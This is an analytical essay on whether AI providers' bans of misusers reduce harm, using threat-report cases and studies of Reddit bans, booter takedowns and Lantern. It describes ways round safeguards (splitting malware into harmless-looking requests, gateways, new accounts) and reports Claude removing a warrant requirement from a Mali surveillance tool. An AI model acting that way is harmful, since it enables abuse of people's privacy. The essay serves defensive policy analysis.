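The Kenyan case, which Anthropic found through OpenAI's tip about a returning actor, is just as hard to classify. Anthropic didn't say whether the two companies were dealing with the same people, or when the Kenyan operator began using Claude. The operator might have moved from ChatGPT to Claude, used both, or had nothing to do with the actor OpenAI had recognised.

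### Chinese operators who still chose ChatGPT

The Chinese propagandists behind both campaigns in OpenAI's June 2026 report used ChatGPT, even though they needed virtual private networks to reach it and risked losing their accounts. They also gave an American company a detailed view of their work, including internal reports on how to avoid detection. They would have had little reason to use ChatGPT if Chinese models could adequately replace it for every task.

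OpenAI found it ironic that the operators had used American AI to attack American AI, and said it couldn't determine why they had done so. In February, it had reported that China's "cyber special operations" emphasised Chinese open-weight models installed locally. The two findings don't necessarily conflict. The operators of one of the June campaigns probably worked for a private technology company with provincial government clients, and a contractor elsewhere may not share a police force's preference for local models.

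Convenience may also have been one reason the operators of the data-centre campaign kept using ChatGPT, even though it refused to write personal attacks on the dissident Li Ying. They asked it for comments in English and Chinese, comic strips about electricity prices, edited photographs, and code to automate their logins on several social media platforms. They also used it to pull usernames out of text for their spreadsheets. To replace it with open-weight models, they might have had to install and maintain one for text and another for images.

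They could also have preferred ChatGPT because they believed it wrote more natural English, which wouldn't mean they needed it. Some accounts in the network behind the second campaign spread the false story about leaked ChatGPT data, and none of those accounts appeared to have posted text from ChatGPT. The network evidently had another source for their posts, either people or a different model.

Criminals also go to considerable trouble to get particular models. The Russian-speaking group with the stolen keys tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased version of Claude, and all of them failed. It attacked roughly 30 AI companies in about four days. The group would hardly have made this effort if it saw all capable models as interchangeable.

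However, for simple tasks, people may have trouble telling which model they're using. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold cheap access to Claude but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model, while its software stole their Anthropic credentials. The fraud depended on customers not noticing the difference, at least until they had installed the software. Anthropic didn't say how many customers noticed or what they used the model for.

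These examples can't show how many actors prefer ChatGPT or Claude to an open-weight model, because OpenAI sees only the Chinese operators who chose ChatGPT, not those who were satisfied running Qwen on their own servers. The June cases do show that some operators still used an American service, despite the inconvenience and risk, when Chinese alternatives were available.

### When is a replacement good enough?

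Open-weight models are generally less capable than the best closed models. This gap matters less to a banned actor than whether the replacement can do the job they need it for. Someone who needs a passable translation, for example, gains little from a model that can also solve research problems in mathematics.

In all but one of the cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report, the actors used the company's less powerful models, so a replacement would only have to match those, not the most capable ones. Developers also can't withdraw a model once someone has downloaded it. If an open-weight model can write convincing scam messages today, actors who have a copy can keep using it for that purpose however many providers ban them.

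#### Translation

Much of the translation described in the threat reports is simple. The Chinese-speaking phishing group asked ChatGPT for short, polite emails from supposed academics, then adjusted the tone and regional vocabulary. The emails still contained implausible contact details. The group would probably have lost little by switching to a model that wrote slightly stiffer English.

Translation is much harder when the user can't check the result. Anthropic described a Chinese operator who knew no Arabic but tried to recruit informants in Syria with access to Uyghur fighters. Claude translated their replies as they arrived and wrote the operator's messages in Syrian dialect. The operator also had it play an Arabic-speaking expert who checked the dialect and military terms. The operator wouldn't have noticed an odd phrase that could have made a recruit suspicious. A replacement for Claude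 would need to be reliable in a regional dialect, which is much harder than writing polite English.

#### Propaganda

The quality of the text often seems to matter less than who posts it. OpenAI described a user connected with Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. The user produced seven tweets with a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. The tweet with the most views, over 150,000, came from an account with more than 600,000 followers, and the one with the fewest, 57, came from an account with 827.

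This is only one batch, and the tweets weren't identical, so wording could explain some of the difference. But it is unlikely to explain a difference of more than 2,600 times. Rybar's popular accounts would probably still have reached a large audience with slightly clumsier tweets from an open-weight model.

A model is easiest to replace when it does only one step of an established organisation's work. Employees and contractors of Russian state media used Claude to translate articles and write captions and headlines. The outlets already had human editors and an audience, so they could give the same work to another model or do it more slowly by hand.

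A2Z is the best evidence that banned users can find it difficult to replace the models they lose. Its operators had used OpenAI's models to create the personas, read the conversations and write the replies, and most of this stopped at once. Even if another model could do each job equally well, they might have had to rewrite their software and prompts and test them in every language. This would help explain why A2Z was silent for more than two months, although other explanations are possible.

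#### Malware

A ban mostly delays actors in cases like those OpenAI reported in October 2025, where its models had apparently given malware developers no new abilities. For example, a Russian-speaking developer used ChatGPT to write and debug pieces of code for stealing passwords and hiding malicious programs. Some of the requests required detailed knowledge of Windows and many rounds of correction, so a model weaker at programming would probably have slowed the work.

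But ChatGPT refused openly malicious requests, so the developer asked for harmless-looking components and apparently assembled them elsewhere. People who run an open-weight model can retrain it to refuse less often. A model that makes more mistakes but accepts direct instructions could be a better tool for someone like this developer.

A user can also make do with a weaker model if they can quickly test its work. The Russian espionage actor's agents kept rewriting malware until security products stopped detecting it. With a less capable model, this might take 30 attempts instead of five, but the actor would still know when it had succeeded. Evading detection gets harder as security companies improve their products, so a model that is good enough for this work today may not be in a year, whereas a model that writes good phishing emails now will probably remain useful.

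#### Autonomous intrusion

Reliability matters most when a model has to carry out a long attack with little supervision. Suppose an intrusion takes 50 steps, every step has to succeed, and the steps don't affect one another. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time would complete about 61% of attempts (0.99⁵⁰), while one that gets each step right 95% of the time would complete only about 8% (0.95⁵⁰).

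The gap narrows if the software detects failures and retries. With one retry per step, the success rate per step rises from 99% to 99.99% for the first model and from 95% to 99.75% for the second. The first model then completes over 99% of its attacks and the second about 88%. These figures are invented, and they assume that a retry is as likely to work as the first try and that a failed step does no damage. In a real network, a failure may alert the defenders, and an error in the model's analysis of the target may make the retry fail too.

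The software around the model therefore strongly affects whether a replacement is good enough. Anthropic concluded from its study of 832 banned accounts that high-risk actors now differ from low-risk ones in orchestration, meaning how well they get AI to carry out a sequence of steps, rather than in technical skill. Much of this software is now public. Several groups in the September 2026 report used PentAGI, a free framework for running attack agents, or similar tools. A user banned by Anthropic still has the framework and can try to connect it to another model.

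The Russian-speaking group with the stolen keys had placed a gateway between its attack software and the models. Such gateways forward requests to whichever model the user selects, so a user can change provider by editing a few settings. But the new model must still be capable of the work, and the group kept trying to reach an unreleased Claude model, which suggests that it expected better results from a stronger one.

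A weaker replacement model might also give defenders more time. Criminals connected with ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, went from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. They used AI to explore unfamiliar systems and to write and run scripts. If a weaker model had taken three days, the victim's security staff would have had a better chance of noticing. No published threat report compares the same attack with Claude and with an open-weight model, so the difference is unknown.

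### Moving to a private machine

The best-documented use of private models in these reports comes from Mali. A consultant used Claude to build Lakana 360, a platform for the state intelligence service designed to monitor about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. It can match a person's voice across different SIM cards, flag people who use encryption, and write an intelligence dossier on any phone number. Claude removed the warrant requirement from the part that writes dossiers at the consultant's request.

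Anthropic banned the consultant but acknowledged that this didn't affect the finished platform, which runs on local models. Those models were already part of the design, so the ban didn't cause the intelligence service to move to them. The consultant apparently considered local models good enough to run inside the platform but preferred Claude for the harder job of building it, and other users might divide the work the same way. If the service wants new features, it will need another programmer or another model, and nobody has reported whether it found one.

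Local models suit an intelligence service particularly well because it can pay for servers and technicians and has reasons, even without a ban, to keep its data away from foreign companies. The Chinese police teams, if their claims are true, were in a similar position. The largest open-weight models may be too expensive for a small group of scammers to run. The group could run a smaller model on an ordinary computer or pay a company to host a larger one, but that company could also ban them.

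Providers learned of the local models in Mali and China only because the people involved also used Claude or ChatGPT. Anthropic learned the platform's design from the consultant's work on it, and the Chinese user pasted reports about local models into ChatGPT. An actor who moves entirely to a private machine no longer leaves this kind of evidence.

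## How much harm can a ban prevent when the actor has alternatives?

A ban reduces harm only while the actor is locked out, and only if whatever they use instead works less well. A small model shows how these conditions combine. All its numbers are invented, because no provider has published real ones.

### A model of an actor who keeps coming back

Suppose an actor works for four months before a provider detects and bans them, then takes half a month to regain access through a new account or another provider. If this cycle repeats, the actor has access for four of every 4.5 months, or 89% of the time.

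Now suppose providers begin to share information. They detect the actor in two months instead of four, and they block 60% of attempts to regain access. Each attempt takes half a month whether or not it succeeds. Since 40% succeed, the actor needs 1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5 attempts on average, and the delay averages 2.5 × 0.5 = 1.25 months. The actor now has access for two months out of every 3.25, or 62% of the time.

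The improvement is this large only if the actor does nothing while locked out. Suppose they switch to an open-weight model that gets them 70% as much of what they want, such as money from victims. Without sharing, they get 0.889 + (0.111 × 0.7), or 97%, of what they would with uninterrupted access. With sharing, they get 0.615 + (0.385 × 0.7), or 88%.

| What providers do | Output with no substitute | Output with a 70% substitute | Output with a 95% substitute |
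|---|---|---|---|
| Ban without sharing | 89% | 97% | 99% |
| Detect in half the time | 80% | 94% | 99% |
| Block 60% of attempts to regain access | 76% | 93% | 99% |
| Do both | 62% | 88% | 98% |
| Keep the actor out forever | 0% | 70% | 95% |

The value of the substitute matters most because it limits how much of the actor's output any ban can prevent. The share prevented equals the share of time the actor is locked out multiplied by the share of output lost by switching to the substitute. If the actor can produce 95% as much with the substitute, even a permanent ban prevents only 5% of the output.

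Within that limit, halving the time to detection reduces the actor's access as much as doubling the delay does. Each additional percentage point of attempts blocked reduces access by more than the last. If detection takes two months, the actor has access 62% of the time when 60% of attempts are blocked, 44% when 80% are blocked, and 29% when 90% are blocked.

These gains depend on the actor making one attempt at a time. If they open ten accounts at once, a provider with a 60% success rate has about a 0.6% chance (0.6¹⁰) of blocking all ten. Bans would hardly delay an actor with large pools of accounts, like the ones Anthropic attributed to Alibaba.

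The model also assumes the substitute is ready to use. Suppose it takes a month to set up. During the first lockout of 1.25 months, the actor produces nothing for a month and works at 70% for the remaining week or so, so output for that cycle falls to 67%. In the next cycle the substitute is ready, and output returns to 88%. A first ban can therefore reduce an actor's output much more than later ones. The influence operation A2Z may be an example, since its known social media accounts posted nothing for more than two months after OpenAI banned it.

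Two other omissions could change the result much more. Some actors may give up, and if half of them quit at the first ban, the group's total output would fall to about 44% even if everyone else continued at 88%. In the model, harm also accumulates at a steady rate, which fits a propaganda firm or a scam centre better than a hacker who can steal a company's data in an afternoon. If a provider takes four months to detect that hacker, a ban can protect only later victims.

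### What happened when Reddit closed forums

Researchers have measured the effects of bans on other online services, where they can often see what people did afterwards. In 2015, Reddit closed several of its user-run forums for harassment. *You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues, 2017) covers r/fatpeoplehate, which mocked overweight people, and a racist forum targeting Black Americans. Reddit let members keep their accounts, so the researchers could follow about 25,600 members across the rest of the site.

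The researchers matched each member of the two closed forums with a similar user of forums that had stayed open, based on account age, number of posts and the votes their comments had received. They measured hate speech by counting words characteristic of the closed forums, excluding those that people often use innocently. Before the bans, the members used far more of these words than their matches did. Afterwards, the gap shrank by 91% for r/fatpeoplehate and 81% for the racist forum.

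About 21% of r/fatpeoplehate members stopped posting on Reddit altogether, compared with 10% of the users matched to them. For the racist forum, the figures were 19% and 16%. Members also created replacement forums such as r/fatpeoplehate2, but within weeks Reddit had closed them or people had stopped using them.

However, part of the fall in hate speech was automatic. Di Lizia and Shevchenko (2026), in *Can hate speech be banned online?*, point out that the earlier study counted posts in forums that Reddit later closed. Suppose a member wrote ten slurs a week in one of those forums and five elsewhere, and after the ban wrote four elsewhere. Their total would fall by 73%, even though their slurs elsewhere fell by only 20%.

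Di Lizia and Shevchenko avoided this problem by leaving out the closed forums. They used more than 2.1 billion comments from 2020, when Reddit closed about 2,000 forums on one day in June. Elsewhere on the site, people who had used those forums wrote about 20% fewer slurs than they would have without the closures. The most active of them also commented 10% more, so they weren't just posting less. Leaving out the closed forums may not explain the whole difference between 20% and the earlier figures, because this study also looked at a different ban and used a different list of words. Still, 20% is the better guide to how much people change their behavior when they lose a place to misbehave.

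An AI ban can also look more effective than it is. When OpenAI bans an operation's accounts, misuse through those accounts stops, even if the operators continue elsewhere.

Reddit's experience is an optimistic comparison for AI providers in other ways too. A hate forum depends on members who read and applaud one another, so scattering them destroys much of its value, while ChatGPT works just as well for a person alone. Reddit's users also still had accounts they could lose if they kept breaking the rules, whereas a banned AI user has already lost theirs. The results also cover only Reddit, and Chandrasekharan and colleagues warned that the bans may have moved the behaviour to other sites. That possibility matters most for judging whether banned users move to another AI provider.

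### What happened when communities moved to their own sites

Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues (2020), in *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?*, followed two communities that left Reddit. One was r/The_Donald, which supported Donald Trump. Reddit stopped most of its members from posting in February 2020, and they moved to a website their moderators had prepared in 2019. The other was r/Incels, a forum for men who call themselves involuntarily celibate, whose members set up their own site after Reddit banned the forum in November 2017.

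The researchers collected over 6 million posts from the 120 days before and after each move. They fitted one straight line to daily activity before the move and another to activity after it, then measured the jump between the two. They left out the 15 days on each side of the move because people behaved unusually then.

| Change at the move, compared with the earlier daily average | r/The_Donald | r/Incels |
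|---|---|---|
| Posts | −55% | −73% |
| Active users | −65% | −116% |
| Newcomers | −30% | −150% |
| Posts per active user | +31% | +123% |

Falls can exceed 100% here because they are measured against r/Incels' average activity for the period. The subreddit had been growing quickly, so its activity was well above that average by the time of the ban.

Posts per user rose after the move because casual members stayed behind, not because the bans made the most dedicated members more active. The researchers looked for identical usernames on Reddit and the new sites, and found 8,651 for r/The_Donald and 286 for r/Incels. These people had been unusually active before the move, and they typically posted less afterwards, by about 43% and 31% respectively.

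Horta Ribeiro and colleagues also found that the busiest quarter of these users cut their posting by about 75%. Some of that drop may have happened anyway, because people who are exceptionally busy in one period tend to be less busy in the next. The quietest quarter posted about twice as much as before, which fits this explanation.

The r/The_Donald community also became more hostile. Among posts that mentioned its favourite targets, such as Democrats and leftists, the share that an automated classifier rated as highly toxic jumped by 0.9 percentage points, a 42% increase over the earlier average, and then declined slowly. Toxicity in the r/Incels community did not change significantly.

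Moving to a self-run website resembles moving to an open-weight model, since nobody else can close the account in either case. But the new sites suffered because Reddit no longer supplied them with readers and recruits. A scammer who runs a model privately can still find victims on WhatsApp or dating apps, and loses only whatever quality and convenience the old model provided. The study therefore supports the idea that a self-run replacement can be worse, but it doesn't show how much worse an open-weight model would be.

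The comparison with the Reddit communities works better for actors who have customers. For example, an operator who resells access to Claude has to tell customers where to go after a ban, and some casual customers may not follow. Researchers could track the Reddit communities because those communities publicised their new addresses, but an actor who moves to a private model has no reason to tell anyone.

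### Takedowns of attack-for-hire services

Services that sell cyberattacks have more in common with misuse of AI. For a few dollars a month, a "booter" floods a website or a home connection with traffic until it stops working, and the customer needs almost no technical skill. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) measured the effects of a large police operation against booters that began in December 2022. Some of the researchers had helped the police monitor booters before the operation, which gave them unusually good data.

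On 14 December 2022, the police seized the web domains of 48 booters, about half of those then operating. In May 2023 they seized the domains of 11 booters, nine of which had also lost domains in December. Visitors to a seized domain reached a warning page run by the researchers, who could see who kept trying to get in.

Most of the operators who came back did so quickly. After the first wave, 25 of the 48 booters returned, half of them within 19 hours. After the second, all 11 returned, half of them within 42 hours. Operators typically took two hours to get a site running on a newly registered domain after the second wave, down from eight after the first. Because the numbers are small, the researchers did not test whether the differences could be due to chance.

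After the first wave, the returning sites had 80% to 90% less traffic than the sites they replaced, even though most had nearly the same name. Some customers didn't realise for months that a service was gone, and their software kept sending attack orders to a dead address.

Attacks recovered much sooner than the sites did. Vu and colleagues measured attacks using two networks of decoy servers that record attempts to misuse them, alerts from a security company's customers, and the totals that booters publish about themselves. The first wave reduced attacks worldwide by 20% to 40%, but for six weeks at most. The second wave had no clear effect. Even the first result may overstate the effect of the police action, because attacks often fall around Christmas anyway.

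Several things probably helped the market recover. Two large booters, which accounted for over half of the attacks that booters reported, survived both waves, and new ones opened. About a quarter of the visitors to seized sites tried more than one of them, which means many customers already knew of other booters.

An AI provider that measured only its own service would miss a recovery like this one. Even if OpenAI could show that a group of scammers now used ChatGPT 90% less, they might still be defrauding as many people as before with other models. Attacks similarly returned to normal while individual booters lost most of their visitors. To measure harm, OpenAI would need an independent source, such as data on victims' payments, that covered the scams regardless of which model the scammers used.

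The comparison with booters is closest for the proxy services that resell AI access. Both need customers to find them, and both depend on legitimate companies that can cut them off. The comparison is much weaker for a single actor who opens a new ChatGPT account, because that actor gets the same model back at once, while a booter that returns under a new name has to rebuild its customer base.

The police also had powers that AI providers lack. They arrested operators, identified customers and visited some of them in person. Britain's National Crime Agency set up fake booters, let people register and then warned them that they were breaking the law. Afterwards, members of a popular hacking forum seemed more afraid of arrest than they had been five years earlier, and arrest is a much greater threat than losing a Claude account.

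Still, two findings suggest that some people are easily put off. Almost half of the booters in the first wave never returned, and some operators had left the market a few weeks before it. An earlier British campaign, which Vu and colleagues also describe, spent a few thousand pounds on search advertisements telling people that these attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing for about six months while attacks on other countries kept rising, but the effect disappeared soon after the advertisements stopped.

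The people who stop after a warning are probably the least committed. That would explain why half the booters survived the first wave but all of them survived the second, which mostly hit operators who had already chosen to continue after the first. If AI misuse works the same way, a provider's first ban will remove the casual offenders, and its later bans will increasingly hit people who have learned how to return.

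### Lantern and the sharing of signals about child abuse

None of these studies tests what happens when companies warn one another about users they have banned. The nearest large example is Lantern, a programme through which companies share signals about child sexual exploitation. The Tech Coalition, an industry group, launched it in 2023. According to the group's *Lantern transparency report 2025*, Lantern had 31 members by the end of 2025, including Meta, Microsoft, Discord, Roblox and three financial companies.

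A Lantern member that finds abuse on its own service can upload a signal, such as a web address, the digital fingerprint of a known image, or details of an account. Other members search their own records for it. Lantern doesn't close accounts automatically, and members may act only if they find a breach of their own rules. Members shared 983,602 signals in 2025, of which 6,941 (0.7%) were information about accounts. Nearly all the rest were web addresses and file fingerprints.

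A warning from one company can help another find a banned user who has returned. For example, Meta found a 17-year-old in Brazil who appeared to have coerced at least two girls into producing sexual images, and shared signals about him. Roblox used those signals to find alternate accounts linked to someone it had already banned for child exploitation content. Roblox's own checks had missed these accounts, or at least had not yet led to a ban.

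In another case, the payments company Block used signals from Meta to identify 18 Cash App accounts connected to suspected sales or purchases of abuse material. Block closed the accounts and reported them to the authorities. It would have had difficulty recognising the transactions as abuse without Meta's information.

Lantern publishes yearly totals of the actions its members took because of signals. The 2024 figures come from the Tech Coalition's *Lantern Transparency Report 2024*.

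| Action by companies that received signals | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 102,082 | 31,504 |
| Web addresses | 135,077 | 27,646 |
| Images, videos and other content | 7,048 | 17,778 |

These totals exclude any action the company that sent the signal had already taken, so they come closer than a provider's own count of bans to measuring what sharing adds. They are minimums because companies report voluntarily, and 26 supplied figures for 2025.

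It is much harder to tell whether Lantern became more or less effective. The number of accounts fell by 69% in a year when the number of companies actively participating rose from 12 to 23. Offenders might have been avoiding the members' services, members might have been catching more of them without help, or the signals might have got worse. The Tech Coalition attributes year-to-year changes partly to how companies process signals and record results. It also acknowledges that members are sharing less account information, and that some signals are about old activity that other companies have already dealt with.

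The totals count accounts, not people, and they don't record how many offenders came back, so a ban still counts as a success if the person opens a new account the next day. The case studies include arrests and the rescue of an infant, which are much better evidence that harm was prevented, but the Tech Coalition chose which cases to publish.

AI providers could copy much of Lantern's approach. Lantern combines human review with a common set of labels, and it includes payment companies, which can see transactions that a chatbot provider can't. It publishes the totals that the Frontier Model Forum keeps private. It also has many more members than the Forum's six, which helps when offenders move to another platform. But BSR, which assessed Lantern's effects on human rights for the Tech Coalition, warned that offenders may move to smaller companies with fewer resources to stop them. In AI, those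 could be the small firms that host open-weight models.

But companies can cooperate unusually easily against child abuse, because they agree that it is wrong and can recognise a known image by its fingerprint wherever it appears. Two requests for a phishing email, however, may have no words in common, and AI providers disagree about whether some uses of their models are harmful. Even with Lantern's advantages, BSR was concerned that signals lose context when they pass between companies, which makes mistakes more likely. The risk would be greater if the evidence were a summary of someone's chats.

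Lantern's members shared 5,641 signals about AI-generated abuse in 2025, up from 327 the year before. Social media companies supplied all of these signals as web addresses, most often links to apps that turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. The Tech Coalition planned to involve more companies that offer AI products in 2026 and to create a working group for them.

### Do bans matter if actors move on?

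The case against relying on bans is that users can get around them. Booters returned within days, and the operator of the banned research platform for life scientists was using Claude again just as quickly. Actors who don't return can use another company's model or run one themselves. For an actor who needs only translations or short emails, the substitute may be worth at least 95% as much as the original. The mathematical model then predicts that sharing information about banned users reduces the actor's output from 99% to 98%. A provider would have to weigh that one-percentage-point reduction against the cost of the scheme and the honest customers it might ban by mistake.

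This argument is persuasive for simple tasks, but it is easy to overstate. Not all actors who can move on do so, and moving may take effort. Of the 48 booters in the first wave, 23 never came back. A ban by a single provider also takes little effort, so it can be worthwhile even if it prevents very little harm. The argument is a stronger objection to elaborate sharing schemes than to closing an account plainly used for fraud.

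#### Cost and delay

Vu and colleagues defend takedowns because they make an illegal service less reliable, harder to advertise and harder to run. Committed people will still carry out attacks, but there will be fewer attacks if only skilled people can carry them out. Bans could similarly reduce AI misuse if they made capable models a nuisance for casual criminals to use.

A banned actor will tolerate more trouble to return if the substitute is worse. Suppose a scammer earns $1,000 a month with the model they were banned from and $700 with an open-weight one. If a new account lasts two months, it is worth $600 to the scammer, so they should stop trying to return once getting an account takes more than $600 worth of money and effort. If the substitute brings in $950 a month, a new account is worth only $100.

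Providers will therefore find it easiest to keep out the actors who lose least by leaving. If fewer banned actors return, it could mean that substitutes have improved, even if the provider's defences have not. An actor who works hard to return is probably losing something substantial while banned.

A delay can also prevent more harm at some times than at others. The police often act against booters just before Christmas, when more people are playing online games and attacks on them rise. A six-week reduction that covers the holidays prevents more harm than the same reduction in a quiet period. A2Z's known accounts were silent during elections in the EU, the UK and France. OpenAI's ban may not have caused all of that silence, but an influence operation that resumes in late August is too late to influence a June election.

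#### Intelligence

Another argument for bans is that providers learn about the actors. OpenAI and Anthropic have published details of propaganda methods, malware and surveillance systems that might otherwise have stayed secret, and other companies have used some of these details to recognise the same people.

But providers learn these things mostly by watching an actor use the model, and after a ban they can't do that unless the actor comes back, as the research platform's operator did. An effective ban can therefore leave a provider knowing less about an actor who is still active elsewhere.

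Police have sometimes dealt with displaced users by controlling the place they move to. When the authorities closed AlphaBay, an illegal online market, many of its users went to a rival called Hansa without knowing that the Dutch police were already monitoring its server. AI providers could do something less drastic by warning each other before a ban. If OpenAI warned Anthropic before banning an actor, Anthropic could look for new accounts with the same habits and continue gathering evidence after the actor moved.

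While a provider watches an actor instead of banning it, the actor can keep using the model. Another week of observation might be reasonable for a propaganda network with a few hundred followers, but it would be very hard to justify for someone breaking into a hospital's computer systems or coercing a child. Providers would also need to assess honestly whether they were learning anything new, since curiosity could become an excuse for not banning a paying customer.

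#### Denying access to the strongest models

Bans can prevent the most harm when the actor has no good substitute. If a closed model can carry out an attack that no open-weight model can, the actor loses a full month of output for each month without access. In that case, sharing information about banned users would cut the actor's modeled output from 89% to 62%.

This advantage lasts only until open-weight models catch up. Suppose that takes nine months. A lasting ban on the first day would deny the actor the ability for all nine months, and defenders could use the time to fix the weaknesses the attack depends on. But suppose the provider takes four months to find and ban the actor, who regains access two weeks later. The actor has lost the ability for only those two weeks, and open-weight models won't catch up for another four and a half months.

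It therefore makes more sense to check people before giving them access to the most dangerous abilities than to ban them afterwards. A provider that first verifies a security researcher's identity doesn't have to detect misuse as quickly later. It will still need to ban verified users who turn out to be dishonest and people who steal verified accounts, but it will have far fewer people to watch.

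Distillers are a separate case because they may be improving the substitutes for everyone else. If outputs collected from Claude helped raise the value of an open-weight model from 60% to 70%, the output of an actor facing both modeled sharing measures would rise from 85% to 88%. That is a small change for one actor, but it would apply to every banned actor who used the improved model, and no later ban could reverse it. The size of the effect depends on how much distillation improves open-weight models.
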